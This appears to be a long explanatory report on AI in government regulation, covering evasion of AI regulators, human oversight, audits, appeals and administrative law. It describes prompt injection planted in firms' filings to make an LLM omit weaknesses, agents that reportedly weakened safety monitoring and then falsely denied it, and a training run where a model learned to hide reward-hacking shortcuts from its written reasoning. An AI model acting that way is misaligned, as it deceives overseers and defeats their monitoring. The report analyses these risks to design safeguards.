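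Even when agents make negotiation easy, the neighbours still have an incentive to bluff. Each benefits from the quieter machine whether or not they pay, so each has a reason to tell their agent to say they don't mind the noise. If more than 400 of them did this, the others would together offer less than €30 and the bakery would keep the old machine. If the neighbours instead had a legal right to quiet, the bakery would need permission from all 1,000, and any one of them could demand most of the gain. Someone would also have to make a rule about which side has the right to begin with.

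People might also instruct their agents to bargain too hard. The bakery deal creates a gain of €20 a night to share. If each side's agent refused to accept less than €15 of that, there would be no deal. Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to choose an agent's preferences could produce a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from trade.

Gaps in ability between agents cause another problem. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so a company with an expensive agent could keep most of the gain from thousands of small bargains. They suggest giving everyone's agents equal amounts of a special currency to bid for shared resources. They would consider the result fair if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. But they accept that a better agent could still bid more cleverly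 with the same budget.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist Broughel (2026) calls it a "fantasy" that personal agents could replace shared rules with millions or billions of separate negotiations. According to Broughel, the legal scholar Nick Caputo also rejects the idea. Caputo expects government bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps grow with it, because society will still need a way to reason, decide and remember on a large scale.

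The objection is strongest for harms that people don't know about. A spoofer's victims can't send an agent to bargain with the spoofer, because the scheme works only while they believe the spoofer's orders are real. Bargaining looks more promising for local, visible conflicts between a few people, such as two families who want the same holiday house. A public authority could allow bargaining in those cases while keeping general rules against fraud and manipulation.

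Broughel and Caputo disagree about whether AI would make the authority better. Broughel argues that AI could help agencies do more while leaving their officials' incentives unchanged. A regulator reluctant to halt a profitable boom, for example, won't necessarily act sooner just because its software detects the danger sooner. In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies' decisions directly. Automated holds would be a good place to try this. If a regulator published each hold with its reason and outcome, outsiders could use their own AI systems to look for mistaken ones.

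## Can regulated firms deceive or overwhelm an AI regulator?

Developers usually test regulatory software on past cases, from a time when nobody was trying to avoid it. Once an authority starts using the software, firms learn what it flags, and some change their behaviour. The software will therefore probably perform worse in use than it did in tests.

Suppose a customs authority finds that 1,000 loads of unsafe phone chargers entered the country last year, 900 of them in shipments worth more than €1,000. It decides to open every shipment above that value, a rule that would have caught 90 per cent of last year's unsafe loads. But importers soon notice which shipments officers open, and they split 600 of the 900 loads into two shipments worth less than €1,000 each. The rule now catches only the other 300 loads, or 30 per cent of the total, though it still scores 90 per cent when tested on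 last year's records.

Because officers open only large shipments, the new records leave out the chargers in small ones. The authority could add up each importer's shipments over a month, but some importers would then use several names. Splitting a load doesn't prove guilt, since an honest importer might do it to avoid an inspection delay.

### Traders who adapt to a detector

In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman measured this kind of adaptation in a simulated stock market. In a typical run, the manipulator used spoofing to raise the price of shares it had already bought. The researchers trained a neural network to distinguish the manipulator's orders from a market maker's, and it caught every manipulation in the test. They then trained a second network to disguise the manipulator's orders as a market maker's while changing them as little as possible. They did this for three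 rounds, each time training a new detector on all the disguises so far.

| Manipulator's strategy | Caught by the previous detector | Caught by the new detector | Effect on the price (original = 1) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100% | 1.00 | 411 |
| First disguise | 0.59% | 100% | 0.50 | 362 |
| Second disguise | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 310 |
| Third disguise | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | 303 |

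A detector with a perfect score caught about 12 of 2,048 cases after the manipulator adapted to it. But each disguise weakened the manipulation. A trader who made the same trades without fake orders earned 324, so by the second round the manipulator gained nothing by cheating.

A real regulator would be in a worse position than the researchers, who gave each new detector labelled examples of the latest disguise. A regulator can get such examples only by catching manipulators, and its existing detector would miss almost all of them. The harm would then depend largely on how long the regulator took to find the first few cases. Wang and Wellman also accept that a cleverer disguise might preserve more of the manipulation's effect.

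Evasion doesn't require advanced AI. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had a simple search program try 80 trading schedules in a simulated market for each of 24 combinations of market conditions and controls. They penalised any schedule that raised an alert under a known set of surveillance rules. The 24 chosen schedules raised no alerts in 2,400 test sessions, and most still benefited from moving the price, though generally not by enough to cover their trading costs.

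The schedules were also less effective on new data. When the researchers replayed some of them on real share prices, which were more volatile than the simulated ones, the schedules raised alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. After the program searched again using real prices, its schedules raised alerts in three or four periods.

A separate detector, which the search had not tried to avoid, caught all 2,400 sessions. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, lawful market maker, so it would burden an honest firm. Nandi and colleagues warn that they trained this detector on schedules of the same general type, so it might miss other types. When they made the program try to avoid all their detectors at once, it could not find a schedule that avoided every alert, which supports using several detectors that work differently.

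The researchers also asked an LLM, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to design evasive schedules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. Such refusals might stop a casual user, but a firm could use ordinary search software instead, as the researchers did.

### Filings written to influence an LLM

An LLM receives both an agency's instructions and a firm's filing as text, and it may fail to distinguish between them. A firm can therefore include wording meant to steer the model rather than inform the official, a practice known as prompt injection. For example, if an agency asks an LLM to list the weaknesses in a bank's risk report, wording in the report could lead the model to leave one out. The official would see a list that looks complete and have no reason to check for omissions.

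Some agencies now use AI to sort public comments, which creates the same risk. An official may also struggle to find out why the AI gave a comment a particular label. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Lee that people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

Kurshan and colleagues list prompt injection among a growing number of attacks that safeguards have not stopped. They add that financial firms depend on a few suppliers, which exposes both the firms' and the regulators' models to attack. They don't estimate how often an attack on a regulator would succeed. An agency could measure this for its own system by adding prompt injections to copies of old filings and checking whether the LLM's conclusions change.

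Even a low success rate could be too high. If one attempt in 100 worked and a firm made 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The agency can limit the damage by restricting what the LLM may do. A successful attack may prevent scrutiny altogether if the LLM can close cases, but only delays it if the LLM just sets the order in which staff read the filings. Staff would also catch some attacks by reading a random sample of the original filings, though this would use up some of the time the LLM was meant to save.

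A firm can also influence an LLM without planting instructions, by learning which phrases the model treats as signs of low risk and using them wherever they are true. This is harder to forbid, because firms already pay lawyers to present them favourably. The LLM's risk score could then come to measure how well a firm writes.

### Cheap comments

An LLM can also help people send an agency more text than its staff can read. Broughel argues that this could ruin notice and comment even if every submission is lawful. A substantive comment used to require specialist knowledge and perhaps a lawyer's time, so an agency could infer that the commenter had something at stake and probably something worth saying. Now anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing. Agencies may respond by discounting all comments, and informed people would then have no reason to write them. Broughel compares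 this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling.

Suppose it takes an hour to read a comment carefully, and 200 of the 1,000 comments on a rule are useful. Staff who read them all spend five hours per useful comment. If AI adds 9,000 plausible but empty comments, that rises to 50 hours. An agency willing to spend up to 20 hours per useful comment would read everything in the first case but nothing in the second, and so would miss all 200 useful comments.

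The loss would matter because comments change rules. Broughel cites a GAO survey in which almost all of the 52 federal programme offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes.

Broughel's argument is strongest for claims that an agency can't easily check, such as a firm's estimate of its own costs. If an engineer comments that a proposed brake standard would fail in cold weather, the agency can test the brakes, whether or not AI wrote the comment. Before AI, the expense of writing comments also kept out people who had something to say. Broughel notes that the biggest regulated firms have long dominated the process, sometimes by submitting more technical material than others could afford to answer. AI lowers the cost of both producing such material and answering it.

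Mass comment campaigns existed before LLMs. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments on the repeal were fake.

The number of comments was growing anyway. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts the comments that agencies published on the main federal rulemaking website. The annual average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. A few rules that attract huge campaigns account for much of this.

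Comment totals can also be wrong. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov let a commenter claim to represent up to 999,999 people and added that number to the count (Marcum and Haddad 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). Reporters cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000.

Evidence that AI is behind recent campaigns is weaker. Planning Magazine reported that Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against a rule to phase out gas appliances. Opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report carried by Government Technology. But CiviClick's chief executive told Canary Media that the company had not used AI in that campaign.

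There is firmer evidence that some campaigns used people's names without permission. Canary Media also describes a campaign that another firm ran against air quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, in which ten supposed senders said they had sent nothing. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials elsewhere have received seemingly fake messages against renewable energy.

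The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* looked at 144 comments in two FCC proceedings. Detection software classed 131 of them as entirely human and two as entirely AI-generated. Most of the 144 came from industry and advocacy groups, so the result can't rule out AI use in mass campaigns. But these are the expert comments that Broughel expects AI to devalue, and people still appear to have written nearly all of them in this small sample.

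The number of letters shouldn't sway a US agency, which has to answer their arguments rather than count them, but it may still sway a board divided 7–5. An agency could have an LLM search the letters for new arguments, if it can protect the LLM from text written to steer it.

### Random inspections, penalties and identity checks

Firms can't learn to avoid a random inspection. Random inspections correct biased data, and they also make splitting shipments riskier. If officers open each parcel with probability r, the chance that they open at least one of k parcels is

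1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

If the inspection rate is 2 per cent, officers have a 2 per cent chance of opening a single shipment, but a 33 per cent chance of opening at least one parcel if the same goods are split into 20.

The drawback of random inspection is that it requires many checks. In 2025, EU customs officers checked one in every 15,385 low-value items. If they had chosen those items at random, the fine for evading a €3 duty would have had to exceed €46,000 to deter an importer who cared only about money. A fine that large would be unfair, so an authority also needs targeted inspections. It could also open the rest of an importer's parcels whenever a random check finds a violation.

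Penalties for false filings discourage fake comments without charging honest people to comment, but they deter only people whom investigators can identify. Nine months after the Southern California vote, state lawmakers were still asking prosecutors to find out who was behind the comments, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

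Many offences also require intent. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order, so the owner of a trading program that learned to spoof by itself might not have broken the law, as Byrd (2022) suggests in *Learning Not to Spoof*. Legislators could penalise the conduct regardless of intent, but this would also punish honest mistakes, as the Dutch childcare benefit rules did.

Agencies could also verify commenters' identities. This would stop campaigns from using strangers' names, but real people could still sign text that an LLM wrote for them. Verification would also discourage some valuable comments, such as one from an employee who knows her company's brakes fail in the cold but fears losing her job. An agency could keep accepting anonymous comments and verify identity only where a claim depends on it, for example when 500 people say a product injured them.

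### Secrecy and publicity

Nandi and colleagues' search program could avoid the surveillance rules because the researchers told it whenever a schedule raised an alert. An authority can make such searches harder by keeping some criteria secret. For example, it could publish the €150 limit for the flat customs duty but not the patterns its software uses to flag a declaration as possibly false.

Secrecy also hides bad criteria. Outsiders could have objected much sooner if the Dutch tax office had published that it might suspect parents because they held two nationalities. The rule of law requires that people can find out what the law demands of them and contest how officials apply it. Someone who doesn't know why the software selected them can hardly argue that the selection was wrong.

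Hidden criteria may also hinder the wrong firms. A company that sends 10,000 parcels a month can compare the ones officers open with the ones they leave alone, work out much of what the software flags, and could use this knowledge to evade the rules. A trader who sends ten parcels a month has too few to compare, and so wouldn't know how to avoid suspicion by honest means.

An authority can reduce the conflict by separating the rule from the choice of whom to inspect. It has to publish any rule that it penalises people for breaking, but few people expect a tax office to announce whom it will audit. This distinction weakens as the consequences of being flagged grow. If software freezes a company's account for a month because it matches a secret pattern, the company has been penalised under a rule it couldn't read. An authority could therefore keep its criteria for brief inspections secret,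 but give reasons whenever it holds goods or money.

Outside reviewers with full access could examine the secret part. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, gives "facilitating internal or external review" as one reason for openness about AI, as quoted by Public Citizen. A reviewer could find a criterion based on nationality without revealing the other criteria to smugglers. The public would have to trust the reviewer, but the authority could later publish criteria it had stopped using.

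An authority has less need to keep its criteria secret if they rely on facts a firm can't change without giving up the violation. In Wang and Wellman's experiment, once the detector had learned the first disguise, the manipulator could evade detection only by giving up most of its effect on prices. But a customs criterion based on how a seller describes a parcel may fail as soon as sellers learn of it, because they can easily change the description.

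## How can people oversee decisions they cannot read one by one?

Many governments let software influence important decisions only with human oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policy documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that none of these approaches reliably protects people from an algorithm's mistakes.

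### Approval by a person

A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because an officer who clicks "confirm" two thousand times a day is technically involved in each one. Giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem. Green describes London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often made the opposite mistake, overriding risk-score recommendations to release people and detaining them instead. Explaining recommendations sometimes made people trust wrong ones more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

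Green argues that authorities adopt software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors, which is harder than their original job. This is convincing for a risk score, which gives a reviewer little to check, but less so for an LLM that quotes the tariff note it relied on, because an officer can look up the note. Ascher's verification test distinguishes the two cases.

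More recent experiments suggest that people don't automatically follow AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, received AI advice that contradicted it, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. But participants had answered before they saw the AI's advice, an order that Green lists among the few promising remedies. An official who sees the AI's proposal first may follow it more often. The experiment also didn't measure how often people overlook a problem because the AI hasn't mentioned it.

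Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. DOGE's form also made corrections take extra work, because it required several sentences from anyone who wanted to save a regulation.

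Experts seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that didn't. The four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. An experienced customs officer may therefore be a better reviewer than Green's evidence implies, at least if they have time and a reason to care about mistakes.

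Even a good reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose software gets 1 per cent of a million charges wrong. Officers correct half of those 10,000 errors, but they also overturn 1 per cent of the 990,000 correct charges, so the total number of errors rises to 14,900.

Errors that remain: 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000

New errors: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900

Total: 14,900

The approval step has increased the number of wrong charges by almost half. An approval step is more likely to add errors as the software becomes more accurate, because reviewers have fewer wrong charges to fix and more correct ones to change by mistake.

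### Who is responsible for a signature?

Requiring a person to sign off on decisions can also shift blame to that person from those who built or chose the system. Green recounts how Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the three companies behind the system also blamed its operators. The investigators did make a serious mistake, but they hadn't chosen the system. Their department had, and the chief himself had said that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

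A useful test of responsibility, from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is whether one can trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. An officer who confirms two thousand charges a day fails that test. The manager who set the workload and the threshold may pass it, and so should sign for those choices and the resulting error rate. Otherwise approval may become what Tech Policy Press's *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls "procedural theater".

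Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that their form of human oversight works, and then win public approval. An authority could get that evidence by planting 100 false charges among the real ones that officers review. If officers stop 90 of them, their approval is a useful check, but if they stop only 12, the authority needs another safeguard.

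### Random audits

People can also give up reading every decision and judge the system's overall performance. Suppose auditors pick n decisions at random, work out the right answer to each and find no mistakes. If the software's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 3,000 decisions, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If auditors check a sample of about 3,000 decisions and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. If they find one error, that limit rises to about 0.16 per cent. The calculation doesn't depend on the total number of decisions, so the same sample size works for a million charges or a billion. At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks take 500 hours.

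An error rate just below 0.1 per cent would still mean almost a million wrong charges in a billion, and they could all fall on the same people. Suppose 1 per cent of charges go to importers of musical instruments. A sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of their charges, and even if all 30 were correct, the error rate for these importers could still be nearly 10 per cent. To give them the same assurance, the auditors would need to check 3,000 instrument charges. Doing this for 20 groups would take 60,000 checks, or about six auditors working for a year. Someone also has to identify the right groups to check. The IRS doesn't record race, so an ordinary breakdown of its audits wouldn't have revealed the racial disparity that outside researchers found.

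Auditors also make mistakes. If they miss half the errors in the cases they check, a sample of 3,000 in which they find none supports an upper limit of 0.2 per cent on the error rate. They should work from the original documents without seeing the software's answer, because automation bias could otherwise affect the audit too. They also need the right standard, since an auditor who only checked whether each Robodebt demand followed the averaging rule might have found almost nothing wrong. When professionals disagree about a product's tariff code, there may be no right answer to compare with.

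An audit also does nothing for a person outside the sample whom the software has wrongly charged. That person has to appeal.

### Appeals

YouTube's Content ID is an example of appeals on a very large scale. It scans uploaded videos for copyrighted material and lets rights holders block a video or take its advertising revenue. It enforces private claims rather than public rules, but few regulators make nearly as many decisions. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 0.54 per cent of the automated claims that year, and that more than 65 per cent of disputes ended in the uploader's favour. If nearly all of the 2.2 billion claims were automated, uploaders disputed about 12 million and won about 7.7 million of those disputes.

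The reversals amount to about 0.35 per cent of all claims, but the error rate would be 65 per cent if undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones. The true rate is probably between these figures, because people are more likely to dispute a claim that is wrong. The dispute figures alone can't narrow the range much further.

YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a dispute counts as resolved for the uploader if the rights holder withdraws the claim or fails to answer within 30 days. Some rights holders may have had a valid claim and not defended it, so the figures don't establish that 65 per cent of the disputed claims were wrong.

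In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID directly by privately uploading several thousand videos and comparing its flags with what copyright law allowed. It flagged 45 per cent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 per cent of those it should have flagged. They found the technology advanced and blamed the wrongful flags on "copyright trolls", who claim rights they don't have. The first figure is a share of the lawful test videos, not of all flags, and it depends on which videos the researchers chose. Still, it shows that Content ID can very often wrongly flag some kinds of lawful video even with a dispute rate of about half a per cent.

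Uploaders have little reason to complain when little money is at stake. In more than 90 per cent of copyright claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak, rights holders chose to leave the video online and earn money from it. An uploader with 50 viewers would lose a few cents. Someone wrongly charged a €3 duty has similarly little reason to complain.

An authority could easily misread its own figures for this reason. Suppose two systems each make a million charges. The first gets 1 per cent wrong, and a tenth of the people it wrongly charges appeal. The second gets 10 per cent wrong, but its notices are so confusing that only one wrongly charged person in a hundred appeals. Both receive 1,000 valid appeals. Michigan's fraud system resembled the second. People whom either system undercharges won't appeal.

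Appeals are more useful if, after each successful one, the authority searches for other decisions with the same fault and corrects them all. Australia's department failed to do this when tribunals rejected debts it had calculated by averaging income. The authority's random audits should also include decisions that nobody contested.

### Logs, holds, stages and shutdown

An authority needs a log to find every decision with the same fault. For each decision, a useful log records the facts the software received, the model version, the rule applied, the reason given and any action an official then took. If an update in January introduces an error and someone notices in March, the authority can use the log to find and refund everyone affected without waiting for complaints.

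Logs are useless if nobody reads them, or if the people with access don't want them read. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that officials sometimes expose abuses by leaking or whistleblowing, while AI systems will keep the government's secrets by default. It raises the question of whether such systems could report automatically to Congress. Those reports might partly replace warnings from people like Colleen Taylor, who alerted her managers to problems with Robodebt.

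Holding disputed money until the dispute is settled limits the harm while people look for mistakes. YouTube does this with the advertising revenue from a disputed video, then pays it to whoever wins. A tax authority could do the same with contested money. It could also copy YouTube's 30-day limit, so that a contested charge lapses unless an official defends it in that time. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, debts stood unless people disproved them. Firms might use AI to contest every charge, however. If an authority received 100,000 objections a month and could answer only 10,000, it would have to drop 90,000 charges, many of them correct.

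Staged expansion means giving the software more decisions only as evidence of its accuracy accumulates. If an authority will accept about 100 wrong decisions at each stage, the audit formula gives a schedule for the expansion.

| Audited decisions without an error | Error rate supported at 95% confidence | Decisions allowed at the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 100,000 |
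| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | 1,000,000 |

Introducing the software in stages works only if the next stage resembles the last. The stages may differ because authorities tend to start with easy cases and firms begin to adapt once the software affects them. An authority should return to an earlier stage when it adopts a new version of the model, though an official who has already promised the savings will be reluctant to do that.

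Somebody also needs the power to shut the system down, but the power alone isn't enough. Australia's government could have stopped Robodebt at any time, yet let it run for more than four years. An authority could set the conditions for a shutdown in advance, such as ten errors in a monthly audit of 3,000 decisions, and let a body that doesn't depend on the system's savings order it. Courts may be too slow to do this. Lawfare warns that AI could let the government act before a judge can intervene, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards.

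The harder problem is operating after the software is shut down. If customs has dismissed its officers, it must either hold up every parcel or let them all through uncharged. It could keep enough staff to run one port without the software for a day every few months. This would cost money, but it would preserve skills and show whether customs could actually use its power to shut the software down.

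### Can one AI check another?

A second AI system could read every decision, which people can't. Suppose the first system makes a million charges and gets 10,000 wrong. The second flags 95 per cent of those errors, along with 1 per cent of the correct charges. People then have 19,400 cases to examine instead of a million, and the second system misses 500 errors.

These figures depend on the two systems making different mistakes. Even models from different companies can make the same mistake, as three chatbots did about New York tax. If the checker caught only 40 per cent of the first system's errors, it would miss 6,000. An authority might not notice this weakness if it had tested the checker on artificial mistakes. It should test the checker on real errors that human auditors have found, and keep auditing a random sample of the decisions that the checker passes.

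A checker is more likely to catch mistakes if it does a different task from the system it checks. Ordinary software can recalculate the duty, while one LLM checks that the quoted tariff note exists and another makes the importer's best case against the charge. None of them has to repeat the original reasoning, so they are less likely to repeat its mistakes.

The system under review must also be unable to interfere with the checker. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied it. An authority should therefore run its monitoring on computers that the monitored agents can't change, and shouldn't rely on an agent's account of its own actions.

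### Caputo's lessons from administrative law

Governments have long supervised bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that they can supervise AI in a similar way. A legislature creates an expert agency because it can't master air pollution or banking itself. But the agency then has better information than the legislature and may drift from its purpose, for instance by favouring the firms it regulates. An AI system poses the same two problems. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, but the reasoning applies just as well to customs or consumer finance.

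Administrative law deals with this partly by limiting what an agency may decide and giving it a principle to follow. It also requires a procedure in which the agency considers the whole record, hears from the people affected and gives its true reasons. A judge who can't tell whether a pollution limit is right can still tell whether the agency ignored an important study.

For the late-fee cap, a legislature might tell an AI system to find the lowest fee that covers banks' costs. The system would have to answer public comments and explain its figure, and an accountable official would accept or reject it. Caputo suggests a similar division of labour for setting the thresholds at which companies must test an AI model for dangers. He sees public comments as a source of legitimacy and of knowledge that the expert lacks.

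The comparison is helpful because it shows that oversight doesn't require full understanding. But procedures work on human agencies partly because officials can lose their jobs or face prosecution and, as Lawfare notes, sometimes refuse orders they think unlawful. An AI system by default has none of these reasons to behave well. An agency's staff also disagree with one another, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all have the same fault.

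Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to inspect a model's internal workings and monitor the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This could give people a better guarantee than they get from human agencies, since nobody can inspect what an official was thinking.

### Does a model write down its real reasons?

Google found a reason for caution in October 2026. During training, a model is scored on its answers and may learn shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions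 became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't scored, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it stop mentioning them in the penalized run.

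The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any model it released. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning would have caught most of them. A reviewer who finds an admission therefore has good evidence of a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

This matters for Caputo's proposal because courts reject decisions that rest on bad reasons. If an agency retrains its AI whenever a judge finds fault with an explanation, the AI might learn to leave out whatever the judge objected to instead of making better decisions. Developers could avoid this by rewarding only the decision, not the written reasoning. The agency would then need another way to know which decisions were right, such as a random audit.

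An authority can also test a stated reason by changing the facts. Suppose software flags a parcel for inspection, and the stated reason is the low declared price of a watch. Staff could resubmit the declaration with a normal price, then with the original price and a different country of origin. If only the change of country removes the flag, the price wasn't the real reason. Staff could repeat this test on a thousand parcels, but it wouldn't work on a human officer who had already seen the original declaration. However, the test can only find influences that somebody thinks to vary.

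### Would AI make agencies easier to scrutinise?

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could help outsiders understand the whole government. Courts have made agencies document so much that the documents themselves have become hard to follow. He gives the example of a US limit on fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. With AI, a legislator or a local campaigner could ask which assumptions the new number depends on and get an answer the same afternoon.

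For the AI that agencies use themselves, Caputo proposes a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Some updates would count as changes to the rule the system applies and would require a new public process. Courts would give more weight to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited it against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy. Google's finding weakens this audit proposal less than it weakens his earlier emphasis on reasons, because auditors can measure whether decisions are right without relying on the explanations given for them.

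Broughel objects that Caputo assumes an agency's displayed reasoning is "the reasoning it actually used". Broughel thinks officials make most decisions outside the public process, which is largely a formality, so AI might produce "better-looking justifications rather than better decisions". For example, a minister might privately promise consumer groups a $10 cap on late fees. The agency's LLM could write 200 careful pages in support of $10, and an outsider's LLM could check every line without discovering that the minister had already promised that number.

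Broughel is right that no analysis of the published document would reveal the promise. But outsiders could give an LLM the agency's evidence and ask it for the best case for $30. If that case is as strong as the published one, the evidence can't have decided the matter, and someone should ask the minister what did.

An agency's use of AI may also leave records that a private conversation wouldn't. An official who wants 200 pages in support of a figure of $10 has to tell the model so, and a log of the instructions would show that the conclusion came before the analysis. But officials who expected outsiders to read the log would word their instructions more carefully, and a government can withhold such records, as HUD did with documents about DOGE's use of AI. So whether AI makes an agency easier to scrutinise depends a good deal on whether the law makes the agency keep and publish its prompts.

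## Is AI-made regulation lawful, and who answers for its errors?

US law has no general ban on using AI to write regulations. Courts apply doctrines developed for human officials and, later, for ordinary computer models. Suppose the head of a consumer finance agency wants to cap late fees at $10, has an LLM summarise the public comments and write the preamble, and signs the result after a quick read. A bank challenging the rule could argue that Congress or the agency gave away power it had to keep, that the agency's stated reasons are inadequate, or that they aren't its actual reasons.

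### Who may make the rule

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress can't tell an agency to make whatever rules it likes. It has to supply an "intelligible principle". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court restated the test as requiring Congress to make clear which general policy the agency is to pursue and where its authority ends. A statute that requires late fees to be "reasonable and proportional" probably does both. The test is easy to pass. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, notes that the Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. The test also applies only to what Congress wrote, so proving that an LLM drafted the rule wouldn't help the bank.

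The bank might do better by asking what the agency handed to others. In a 1940 case described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court allowed this because the boards worked under the commission's authority. In the 2025 case, the Court also allowed the FCC to use a private company to help run a telecoms subsidy fund, because the FCC relied on the company "only for non-binding advice", according to the passage quoted by Notice & Comment.

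If courts treat an LLM like those helpers, an agency may let it propose a $10 cap to an official who is free to refuse. A system that reset the cap every month by itself would be doing more than advising, and the agency would probably need a statute allowing that. An official who signs without reading falls between these two cases. The coal commission had "authority and surveillance" over the boards, which suggests that some actual supervision is required. But courts tend to ask who holds the power to decide, not how carefully they used it.

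### Reasons and comments

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court listed the main ways a rule can fail this test. It fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be the product of expertise. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, point out that this list closely matches the known faults of LLMs. If the preamble to the late-fee rule cites an invented study of cardholders, its explanation contradicts the evidence. If it never mentions that small lenders might raise interest rates, it ignores part of the problem.

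The agency must also consider significant comments. Officials don't have to read each one themselves, but a federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach this duty. An LLM can skew a summary by accident or on instruction. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, a civil rights lawyer warns that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race.

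Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that uses an LLM in rulemaking must justify that use as well as the rule. Courts already require an agency that relies on a computer model to explain the model's assumptions and methods. By analogy, an agency using an LLM would have to explain how it chose and prompted the LLM, how it checked the output, and why it trusts the result.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to be less demanding. They think a court is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the rule is well reasoned on its face and answers the major comments, unless something else makes the court suspicious. A badly reasoned rule will fail whether a person or an AI wrote it. But they advise agencies to have a model propose several standards and then choose among them, because adopting a single proposal without explanation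 could breach the duty to consider alternatives.

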